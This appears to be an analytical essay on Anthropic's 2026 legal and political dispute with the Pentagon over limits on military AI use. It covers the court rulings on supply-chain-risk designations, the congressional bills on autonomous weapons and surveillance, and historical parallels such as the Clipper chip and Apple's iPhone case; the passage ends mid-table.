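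If a supplier's contract forbids the military to use a model in autonomous weapons, the supplier declines to allow one possible use of the model. If it also trains the model to refuse such requests, it controls how the product operates. Under the majority's definitions, the supplier could then be manipulating its product to deny the military a use, even though both sides have read the contract and nobody has hidden anything.

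The best argument for ignoring motive is the Pentagon's concern about reliability in combat, since a refusal during a battle does the same harm whatever the reason. Judges are also badly placed to decide how much of that risk an army should accept. The majority said that decisions involving "assessments of national security" called for "more deference".

Henderson applied the same methods of interpretation, and also considered the law's history, but reached the opposite conclusion. She wrote that Congress had aimed at "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation once it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable, so every such contractor would meet the definition.

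The wording partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that it chose not to require malice for the rest. But lawyers usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by looking at the items before it. Here "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data, which all sound like the work of an enemy. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

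Henderson's reading seems better, mainly because the majority's definition could cover many common software licence terms. Almost every licence declines to allow something, such as copying the program or running it on extra machines. Under the majority's reading, a supplier's main protection would be the requirement that the secretary find a risk to national security, and that would offer little protection if courts defer heavily to the finding.

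The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic without first giving it the notice and chance to respond that Section 4713 normally provides. The department had claimed urgency. Anthropic countered that the government had given itself six months to stop using Claude. Anthropic also asked the department to reconsider, and received the decision on June 4. A second petition, which the court joined to the first later that month, did not change the outcome.

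### How both rulings can stand

Neither court has to follow the other. The Ninth Circuit can review Lin's rulings, but only the D.C. Circuit may hear challenges under section 4713. Her injunction therefore leaves the section 4713 designation in force, and the September decision does not revive the president's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings or the section 3252 designation.

As a result, civilian agencies may buy Claude and defence contractors may use it in their non-military business, but neither the Pentagon nor its contractors may use it in military work. Anthropic's California victory probably makes little difference to its military sales, because section 4713 blocks most of what section 3252 would have blocked, but the victory matters much more for the rest of the company's business.

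Differences in the statutes' wording can explain part of the disagreement. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, which is harder to apply to an American company that argues in public than section 4713's language about "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. A judge could reasonably accept the section 4713 designation and reject the one under section 3252.

Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, based largely on the same four-page memorandum by Michael. Lin treated the memorandum's complaints about Anthropic's "hostile" conduct in the press as direct evidence of retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation. The wording of the statutes cannot explain this disagreement, because the First Amendment applies equally to both designations. The scope of the measures may explain part of it, since the D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion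 from military supply, which looks more like a customer's decision than a ban on private business does. But Lin also found the narrower section 3252 designation retaliatory, so the two courts do disagree about the government's motive.

They also differ on due process. Lin relied heavily on the D.C. Circuit's own decisions, including the one about Hesai, to conclude that Anthropic deserved a hearing before the government acted. A Chinese company on a Pentagon list was entitled to advance notice and an American supplier was not, which is awkward even if the urgency provision in section 4713 explains the difference.

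### The petition for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court (en banc). Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's and with earlier rulings of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company again accused the department of retaliation.

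The petition was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the full court is willing to reverse such panels, but not how often it declines to rehear their decisions. The conflict with the California ruling and the breadth of the majority's definition are better reasons to expect a rehearing.

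Even a victory might come too late to restore Anthropic's position, because the Pentagon says it has already stopped using Claude. If the full court cancelled the designation, the department could buy Claude again but would not have to.

### What a supplier risks by refusing

A supplier that rejects an "any lawful use" term has always risked losing the contract. Since the September ruling, it also risks an exclusion that covers the use of its product in other companies' work. Suppose a small company makes software that translates intercepted messages and sells it mainly through three large defence contractors. If the Pentagon merely declined to buy from the company, those contractors could still include the software in their own systems. A section 4713 exclusion would prevent them from doing so.

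This wider reach is also the strongest reason for having such a power. The government told Lin that ordinary purchasing decisions would not protect it from Anthropic as a subcontractor. She noted that Michael had never mentioned the problem in his memorandum, and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. The department could also require by contract that a particular system work without a particular model, which would address the risk to that system without declaring the supplier a danger to national security.

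The exclusion has not crippled Anthropic. The government cited news reports from April and June that the company's revenue was growing. Lin gave them little weight because her injunction was by then protecting the company from the broader measures. But the narrower section 4713 designation was in force throughout those months, so the growth suggests that a company with many civilian customers can survive it, though a supplier that earned most of its money from defence might not.

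Contractors may also avoid an excluded product for work where it is still legal. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. That may be sensible for a company that cannot easily separate its military work from the rest. An engineer might use Claude to write code for a civilian product, and a colleague might later copy that code into a military one. Removing Claude everywhere would prevent this, but contractors who did so out of caution would recreate some of the boycott that Lin found unlawful.

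Other suppliers can't rely fully on the California ruling for protection. The injunction covers Anthropic, and a district judge's reasoning does not bind other judges, so the next company would have to bring its own case. Lin's order also protects speech rather than refusal. A supplier that turned down a term in private and lost its contract would have no obvious claim under her reasoning, while one that had argued in public would at least have evidence that the government was reacting to its speech. The D.C. Circuit has made it riskier for a supplier to refuse a demand, even though the California ruling makes it somewhat safer to criticize one publicly.

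### The effect on joint refusal

The Google and OpenAI employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" hoped their companies would join Anthropic in refusing. A lawful penalty makes this harder, because each company has more to lose by refusing if the others accept.

The earlier example of two AI companies shows roughly how much harder. Each gets 4 if both refuse. A company that accepts gets 3 if its rival refuses and 1 if its rival accepts. Suppose that refusing alone now brings 0 if the courts block the penalty, because the company loses only the contract, and −8 if they uphold it. With *p* as the chance that the rival refuses and *q* as the chance that the courts uphold the penalty, refusing is at least as good as accepting when

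4*p* − 8*q*(1 − *p*) ≥ 2*p* + 1, or *p* ≥ (1 + 8*q*) / (2 + 8*q*).

| Chance that the courts uphold the penalty | Confidence in the rival needed to refuse |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 75% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 90% |

These figures, which are again illustrative, show that much of the deterrent effect appears while the law is still uncertain. A company that sees only a 25 per cent chance of losing in court must be 75 per cent confident that its rival will refuse, compared with 50 per cent if the penalty were certain to fail. If the September ruling raised the company's estimate of losing to 75 per cent, it would have to be 87.5 per cent confident. With three rivals that decide independently, the same change in its estimate would raise the required likelihood of each refusing from about 91 per cent to 96 per cent.

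The ruling does less to weaken a refusal by every supplier, because the Pentagon would have no substitute. The legal power is therefore most useful against the first company to refuse, before others join. Eight companies have already accepted a "lawful use" term, so a joint refusal would now have to begin with one of them trying to change its agreement or rejecting a new demand.

A supplier's business partners also have more reason to oppose a refusal, because they must pay to remove its model from their products if the government excludes it. They may defend the supplier in court, as Microsoft did in March, but they will also want it to settle. A cautious contractor might choose a model whose maker has already accepted the Pentagon's terms before the next dispute begins. A company could then lose military sales just because its customers expected it to refuse.

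The September ruling may still strengthen one part of the coalition. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that American businesses now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, and CCIA expects uncertainty for technology suppliers generally. Companies with no interest in either red line therefore have a reason to ask Congress for a narrower definition of supply chain risk. If Congress amended section 4713 to require hostile intent, a supplier could openly refuse a term with much less fear of exclusion.

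## Whether lasting rules have followed in Congress and the executive branch

By early December 2026, neither of Anthropic's two limits had become law. They had come closest in the annual defence bill (NDAA) for fiscal 2027, which Congress was still negotiating. The executive branch had meanwhile moved towards fewer limits on military AI.

A statute would be more effective than another supplier's refusal. If Congress made a use unlawful, that use would fall outside all eight suppliers' "lawful use" agreements at once, without any renegotiation.

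### Five proposals in the Senate

Eighteen days after the blacklisting, on March 17, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would ban two military uses of AI that resemble Anthropic's red lines. It would also ban the use of AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, a decision that the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) reserves for the president.

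The ban on autonomous killing applies only to weapons used "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", according to text quoted by Responsible Statecraft. The defense secretary alone could waive it, in writing, according to a summary in congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026).

Four more bills followed between June 2 and June 8, as the Senate Armed Services Committee prepared its draft of the NDAA. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, came closest to Anthropic's position. It would stop the department from developing, buying or using autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions, such as supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships. The department could not use AI to identify Americans across datasets, map their routines and contacts, score them for risk or keep files on them while they are in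 the United States. Exceptions cover cybersecurity and specific, credible threats to the military. AI companies would also have to report a theft of model weights within 72 hours and dangerous model behaviour within a week.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia would allow autonomous weapons under certain conditions. The U.S. Senate bill *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would require that commanders and operators be able to understand, supervise and stop a weapon. The Pentagon's testing director would have to certify any weapon that can choose and attack targets unsupervised. Kelly's bill has no section on surveillance.

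Senator Adam Schiff of California's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would make one named commander answerable for each attack or "class of engagements", however much AI contributed to it. The bill also has the broadest list of forbidden uses. The military could not use AI to infer a person's religion, ethnicity or political identity, whether or not that person is in the United States. Rosen and others had criticised Anthropic's limit for leaving foreigners unprotected.

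The fifth bill, the U.S. Senate bill *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, came from two senior Democrats: Chris Coons, who leads his party on the defence spending subcommittee, and Jack Reed, who leads it on the Armed Services Committee. It would make it official policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, under human oversight. It covers the same three subjects as Slotkin's bill, with more exceptions.

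The two hypothetical cases from the discussion of the suppliers' contracts show how far the bills differ. In one, drones attack vehicles without anyone approving each strike. In the other, purchased phone records are searched for people who went to a consulate and later to a protest.

| Sponsor | The drones | The location search |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Forbidden without "appropriate" human judgment and supervision, unless the secretary signs a waiver | Forbidden without a legal basis specific to the person |
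| Gillibrand | Forbidden | Forbidden for Americans in the country, unless it concerns a specific threat to the military |
| Kelly and Subramanyam | Allowed once the testing director certifies them | Not covered |
| Schiff | Allowed with senior approval and an accountable commander, but a drone that loses its link may not pick new targets | Forbidden without a warrant or similar authority |
| Coons and Reed | Allowed after a review, with "appropriate" human judgment | Needs a warrant, except where the activity follows "applicable provisions of law" |

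Only Gillibrand's bill would clearly stop the drones. Most of the sponsors went further on surveillance than Anthropic's competitors had in their contracts, but the wording of their bills leaves gaps.

The exception in the Coons-Reed bill is the most serious of these. The Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) describes a plain ban on using military AI for mass surveillance of people inside the United States. The bill covers data "regardless of the origin", which seems to include purchased data, but exempts activities that follow applicable law. The Defense Intelligence Agency already believes it may lawfully buy and search location data without a warrant. If a court accepted that view, the ban would forbid little that isn't already illegal. OpenAI's first contract wording has the same weakness.

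Schiff's bill has a gap that may be accidental. Its surveillance bans do not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A similar exclusion makes sense in Directive 3000.09, which concerns only weapons. Under Schiff's bill, however, a government lawyer could argue that a program for searching phone records is an autonomous system and not a weapon, so the bans do not apply to it. A judge would probably resist a reading that leaves the bans with no effect, but the person under surveillance would first have to find out about it and sue.

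In other respects, Schiff's drafting is the most durable. It holds weapons to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so officials could not weaken the requirement by rewriting the principles. The Coons-Reed bill often refers to a current directive "or successor directive", which lets the standard change with the department's policy.

### The Senate committee's text

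The Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Republican majority accepted provisions that largely follow what Coons and Reed proposed and include substantial parts of Kelly's bill. The committee approved the whole $1.14 trillion measure 18 to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

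Under the committee's text, personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The text specifies that operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. The system must give them enough information to monitor it, and must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department must test it under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

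The records and the repository could matter a great deal after an attack like the one on the school in Minab, where accounts of the software's role conflict. A preserved record of how the target was chosen could have helped settle the question, at least for officials cleared to read it.

The firmest rule in the text bans using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". If Congress enacted it, it would bind the government regardless of who was secretary or which company supplied the model. Gillibrand had also wanted to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the committee left that out.

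The requirement for human judgment would be a lasting rule in form, since a future secretary could not repeal it. Its content is less certain, because the Coons-Reed bill does not define "appropriate" much better than the Pentagon's directive does. The bill sets two "levels of human judgment", one for weapons that pose little risk to life if they fail and one for weapons that pose more, but it does not specify what a person has to do before a weapon fires. Kelly's list of operator controls is more specific, but his bill applies it only "to the maximum extent practicable".

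Coons and Reed would also allow some weapons that no human continuously monitors. The secretary would have to find such a weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notify the defence committees, any of which could object within 30 days. Existing law requires only notice and reports. But a committee's objection might have no legal force, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overrule an executive decision without passing a law.

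Who does the checking matters just as much. Directive 3000.09 usually requires three senior officials to approve each stage, while the Coons-Reed bill would assign verification to the under secretary for research and engineering, who would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before fielding. The current under secretary is Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. The committee text relies on the testing director's office for much of the remaining checking, and Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds.

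The text urges the department to use more autonomous weapons and proposes a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. It is less specific on domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. How much that ban adds to current law depends on whether the final bill keeps an exception like Coons and Reed's.

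Slotkin was more optimistic. Before the committee met, she told NOTUS (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*) that inclusion in the base text showed bipartisan agreement, because a controversial provision would have been left out. The agreement is real, and it is probably also why the wording is so flexible. Republicans accepted "appropriate" human judgment, which the Pentagon already claims to require, but not a ban like Gillibrand's.

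### The House bill and the stalled negotiations

The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version on June 5. It would require the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous weapons and military AI and to consider many of the same issues. But the department would decide most of the content of those policies, so the bill would not set a lasting limit.

A House committee wanted to extend Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The directive could then apply to target-recommending software, which Anthropic's red lines did not restrict.

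Some House members wanted a firmer rule. On June 16, Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, proposed in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) that the secretary prohibit the use of AI in offensive lethal force, with exceptions. A revised version that the committee published a week later referred to policies consistent with Directive 3000.09 "or any successor regulation". Because the Pentagon writes that directive, it would decide how strict the limit was.

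The NDAA then stalled over a dispute that had little to do with AI. On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up its version, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Democrats had written most of the safeguards in the bill, but they blocked it because of the war in Iran, as Lee (2026) explains in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*.

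The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines. Its leaders also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a disputed bill on voter identification, before sending the measure to the Senate. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared a bill the full House had passed with one that only a Senate committee had approved. The Washington Sun reported on December 3 that lawmakers were considering stricter controls on AI chips for the final text.

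Outside groups kept pressing for the safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had warned in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that officials could rewrite the directive at any time "with no vote in Congress". On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong guardrails in the final bill.

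A new bipartisan Senate bill that month was more modest. It would have the secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The reports would give the department more information about the models it buys, but would not stop it from using them for surveillance or in weapons.

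### The executive branch's opposite course

Hegseth's January order to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract has largely achieved its aim among the leading suppliers, with Anthropic the main exception. A later secretary could withdraw the order with one signature, but the terms would stay in each existing contract until the parties amended them or the contract ended.

Directive 3000.09 is also open to change. President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite it. That deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. Congress should receive notice of a new version, but existing law gives it no power to reject one. A new directive, whether stricter or looser, would not be a lasting rule, because the next secretary could replace it.

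The draft AI purchasing clause of March 2026 would apply more widely, since it was meant for the whole government. But civilian agencies would be following a purchasing policy rather than a limit set by Congress, so an administration could remove the clause from its contracts.

The NDAA would matter even if its wording on human judgment stayed loose, because the Pentagon can currently drop the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from its policy. Officials could not delete the phrase from a statute, though they could still argue about what it meant.

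### How far the dispute caused the bills

The sponsors themselves linked the bills to the dispute. In June, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Coons, 2026) presented the legislation as following the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist and discriminate against certain AI companies" over safeguards. Newswav reported that Slotkin complained at a committee hearing that the military had "really no law" on AI, and that she blamed Congress. These statements are weaker evidence of a link than the bills' contents, because politicians have reasons to attach a bill to a famous dispute.

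The bills' contents do point to the dispute, because it is hard to explain otherwise why they combine surveillance of Americans with autonomous weapons. The two have little in common as legal subjects, and Congress had dealt with them separately. The 2024 House bill on data purchases, for example, did not address weapons. Anthropic's contract put the two together, and within four months Slotkin, Gillibrand, Schiff, Coons and Reed had all done the same in bills about the Pentagon.

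These bills suggest that Congress is responding to the uses of AI behind the dispute, and not only to the punishment of Anthropic. Kelly's and Schiff's bills, for example, regulate what the military may do with AI and do not change the supply chain laws. In the proposals, public-interest groups that wanted statutory limits on surveillance got more of what they had asked for than companies that wanted protection from blacklisting.

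Other causes also contributed. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) links Kelly's measure to the rapid spread of AI in the wars in Iran and Ukraine. His bill would create a Pentagon office to prevent and respond to civilian harm. Anthropic had never asked for such an office, but it seems an obvious answer to Minab. Liang attributes the Senate's interest to unease about the administration's changes to AI policy in general, beginning with Hegseth's January order. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interprets both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy after quarrels about Iran and the firing of senior officers.

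The June timing is weak evidence either way. Four bills appeared in one week because the committee was about to write the NDAA, and senators who want a provision in it introduce their bills beforehand. Slotkin's bill is stronger evidence of the dispute's influence because she introduced it in March, when she had no particular reason to hurry under the yearly schedule. The nuclear ban, the firmest prohibition in the Senate text, owes the least to the dispute. Senator Ed Markey and three House members from both parties had proposed it in 2023, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had never argued about it.

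If Anthropic and the Pentagon had settled quietly in March, Kelly would probably still have had reason to propose rules for autonomous weapons, and the nuclear ban would still have had supporters. But the defence bill seems much less likely to have included a surveillance clause. That clause is therefore the dispute's clearest contribution, though it is also the part of the committee's text that is weaker than competing proposals.

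### The new Congress and the veto

Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. If Congress finishes the NDAA before then, Republicans will have controlled both chambers while it was written, so the safeguards are unlikely to be stronger than the committee's version. Otherwise, the bill lapses and the new Congress must start again.

A delay would have both advantages and risks for supporters of the safeguards. Democrats will run the committees that write the first draft, so they could begin with Gillibrand's ban on autonomous weapons or Schiff's rules on bought data. But they would lose a text that Republicans have already accepted. The Senate would still need 60 votes to take up most bills, so a bill with only one party's support could fail, as this year's did in July.

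President Trump could veto whatever passes. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely since the election but would still need his signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, so 34 senators can sustain one even if everybody votes. A veto would probably stop a separate bill like Gillibrand's. The NDAA is harder to stop because it also contains military policy that both parties want. Congress overrode Trump's veto of the fiscal 2021 NDAA.

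In the summer Trump also said he would sign no other legislation until he received the SAVE America Act. A bill the president does not sign normally becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, if Congress is in session. But if Congress sends him the NDAA late in December and adjourns for good before the ten days are up, the unsigned bill dies and Congress cannot vote to override him.

The president cannot veto hearings or subpoenas, which the new Democratic majority could use to obtain the contract terms that Warren requested from Hegseth in July.

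## What earlier disputes left behind

The defence bill was still unfinished in early December 2026, so nobody could yet tell whether the alliance around Anthropic's two limits would produce a law. Technology companies, their employees and civil-liberties groups had opposed the US government before, and four of those disputes are especially relevant: the Clipper chip in the 1990s, the Snowden disclosures of 2013, Apple's refusal to unlock an iPhone in 2016, and the protest at Google over Project Maven in 2018. Campaigners can claim some success in all four, but only the Snowden disclosures led Congress to pass a law against the practice in dispute.

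### The Clipper chip

On April 16, 1993, the Clinton White House proposed Clipper, a microchip that would encrypt phone calls but let investigators listen with legal authorisation. Each chip had its own key. The government would keep a copy in two halves, one at the Treasury and one at NIST, the national standards institute. An agent with authorisation would obtain both halves and use them, with data the chip sent during every call, to decrypt the call. This arrangement is known as key escrow. Manufacturers did not have to use the chip, but the government planned to buy so many phones containing it that the rest of the market would adopt it too.

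*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes an opposition that resembles Anthropic's supporters in 2026. Apple, IBM, Microsoft and other companies joined privacy groups in a letter to President Clinton, and one electronic petition gathered more than 50,000 signatures. Only two of the 320 comments NIST received were favourable. Democrats such as Senator Patrick Leahy criticised the plan early, and Republicans such as Senators Conrad Burns and John Ashcroft later attacked its successors.

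In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found that a user could defeat the chip's access mechanism by trying fake versions of the data field until one worked. By 1996 the Clipper proposal was dead, as EFF notes. But the administration still wanted key escrow, now with companies or other private parties holding the keys. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies that committed to building such systems export products with 56-bit keys for two years. The usual limit was 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys.

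Eleven companies formed an alliance to develop the technology, and it grew to more than fifty members. They included Apple, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and RSA, which had all opposed Clipper in 1993. The government had found an offer that could divide the coalition, much as the Pentagon's classified contracts did in 2026. But some members may only have been humouring the White House. RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, attacked the policy in The New York Times while his company belonged to the alliance.

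The policy ended in late 1997, after the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow and the European Commission rejected it. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people from both sides to find out why the government gave up. They conclude that the decisive argument was industry's warning that foreign customers would not buy products to which Washington held the keys. Stewart Baker, the National Security Agency's top lawyer when the plan began, said that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins", but doubted that privacy groups could have won alone.

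Eleven interviews, many with people who have reputations to defend, cannot settle why the policy ended. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, thought that public anger and court rulings, including one that source code is protected speech, had mattered most. But Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House committee on encryption and so was closer to the decision, recalled that the court cases were never treated as important in the policy papers sent to the president. Blaze's discovery, which Kehl and colleagues call the "final death blow" to the chip, cannot explain the end of the wider policy, because the government pursued key escrow for another three years.

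The coalition stopped the plan but did not get a law against it. Congress considered several bills to protect strong encryption, and a right to it "almost became law", according to Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015). The nearest thing to a lasting rule came from a separate bill that the FBI wanted, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, which requires phone companies to make wiretaps possible. Privacy advocates obtained a clause under which a company has to decrypt a customer's messages only if it supplied the encryption and can undo it. They got this protection by bargaining over a bill the government needed, and supporters of limits on military AI hoped to do the same with the annual defence bill.

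The government also found other ways to read encrypted messages. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents that described the agency's secret work to weaken commercial encryption products. Jarvis and Martin think the agency may have invested more in covert methods because it had lost the public argument.

### The Snowden disclosures and the USA FREEDOM Act

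Snowden's documents also revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records contained numbers, dates and durations but not conversations. Liu (2021) explains in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* that the government had obtained them since 2006 under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it demand "any tangible thing" relevant to an intelligence investigation.

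Companies and campaigners again worked together. In March 2015, 47 advocacy groups, technology companies and trade associations sent a joint letter to President Obama, intelligence officials and congressional leaders. The signatories disagreed about the best reforms but all wanted bulk collection to end, according to ARL, an association of research libraries that signed. A House Judiciary Committee page on the *USA Freedom Act* listed supporters as different as Access Now, the software industry's trade body and the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute. The intelligence agencies and the Obama administration also supported the final bill, according to C&RL News' *Washington Hotline*.

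Broad support had not been enough to pass reform before. Members of Congress introduced a first version in 2013, and Senate Republicans blocked a reform bill with a filibuster. But Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, 2015. On May 7 a federal appeals court ruled the phone-records programme illegal in a lawsuit that the ACLU's *NSA, Unplugged* describes. The House passed the new bill about a week later, by 338 to 88. Members of both parties blocked an attempt to renew Section 215 unchanged, and the section lapsed for a day. The Senate then passed the bill by 67 to 32 on June 2.

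The expiry date and the ruling probably explain much of the difference between the two attempts. Defenders of surveillance had a reason to compromise because, without a new law, the government would have lost all of Section 215's powers, including ones that few people objected to. It is hard to tell how much the expiry date and the ruling each mattered, because they came close together and followed an election that changed the Senate.

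The Act required each demand for records to use a "specific selection term", such as a person, an account or a device, so the government could no longer ask for everything held by one phone company or from one state. According to the law firm ZwillGen's *USA FREEDOM Act Signed Into Law* (2015), the Act also prohibited bulk collection under two other powers that might have replaced Section 215.

The new limit still allowed a lot of collection. In terrorism cases, Liu explains, an order that named Alice's phone number could produce the records of her call to Bob and of Bob's call to Charles. If everyone called 100 different people, one number could lead to the records of calls to about 10,000 people. Human Rights Watch (2015) called the bill "much-diluted" but supported it as better than renewing the old law. A member of Obama's intelligence review group, writing for the privacy association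 IAPP, called it the biggest pro-privacy change to US intelligence law since 1978. Both descriptions are reasonable, since Congress had rarely limited these agencies.

In 2018 the National Security Agency said it was deleting three years of call records because phone companies had sent data it was not authorised to receive. EFF reported that the agency later stopped using the phone-records programme. Section 215 itself expired on March 15, 2020, after the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal. The law returned to its 2001 wording, which covers only four kinds of business, including hotels and car rental companies, and requires specific facts linking the person to a foreign power. Investigations that had already begun could continue under the expired rules.

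The limit on Section 215 expired after nearly five years, but only because the power it restricted expired too. The bans on bulk collection under the other two powers had no expiry date. But the Act did not cover data that agencies bought, a gap that became important in 2026.

### Apple and the FBI

In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by Syed Farook, one of two attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI wanted Apple to write software that removed the phone's protections against repeated wrong guesses. Without those protections, a computer making ten guesses a second could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in under 17 minutes.

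Apple refused, arguing that such software would endanger everyone else's phones. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other technology companies filed briefs supporting Apple, as did the ACLU and EFF. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* suggests that the dispute was perhaps the first time people talked about encryption at the dinner table.

The dispute ended before any appeals court had decided whether the FBI could make a company weaken its own product. In late March the government said that a third party had helped it open the phone, and it asked the court to cancel the order. Soon afterwards, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Intelligence Committee circulated a draft bill that would have required companies to help decrypt data. Congress passed neither that bill nor a law protecting companies from such orders.

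Jarvis and Martin suggest that Apple also had a commercial reason to resist, because after Snowden American companies needed to convince foreign customers that they were independent of their government. They also describe how Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who later criticised the blacklisting of Anthropic, classifies technology companies' resistance to surveillance. Companies can insist on formal legal procedure and challenge requests in court, design products so that they are unable to comply, or mobilise public and political support, and Apple did all three.

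Apple's phones had encrypted their contents by default since September 2014, and this design continued to protect customers after the case ended. Users did not have to rely on a contract or on Apple's willingness to fight. The protection had limits, because someone found a way into Farook's phone without Apple's help, and a company can change its designs. Anthropic went to court and argued its case in public, but it had no comparable technical protection.

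### Project Maven

Google employees got a quicker result in 2018. Bloomberg recounts that thousands of them protested after discovering that the company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. They objected to being in the business of war and feared the software could contribute to deaths. Several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

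The dispute was mainly between Google's staff and its managers. The workers did not need votes in Congress or help from competitors, which made success easier but limited what they could win. Google could remove the pledge without anyone's permission, and did so in February 2025, nearly seven years after making it. By the following year, its employees had much less influence over military work.

The pledge also did not cover other suppliers, and the Pentagon continued the project without Google. Senior defence officials had criticised Google for refusing military work while still doing business in China. Bloomberg reports that the dispute set back the Pentagon's development of AI. The protest therefore gave Congress some time to restrict military AI, but Congress did not do so.

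The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI may be a more durable response to an earlier controversy. The Pentagon adopted them in February 2020, probably in part to regain the trust of engineers, and Senator Schiff's 2026 bill would make them binding for autonomous weapons if it passed.

### The four outcomes

| Dispute | Demand or disclosure | Main allies | Safeguard sought | Legal form of the outcome | How long it lasted |
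|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip, 1993–96 | Encrypted phones to which the government held the keys | Computer companies, cryptographers and privacy groups | No built-in government access | Plan dropped, with no statute against key escrow | The government proposed other versions until 1997 but never made escrow compulsory |
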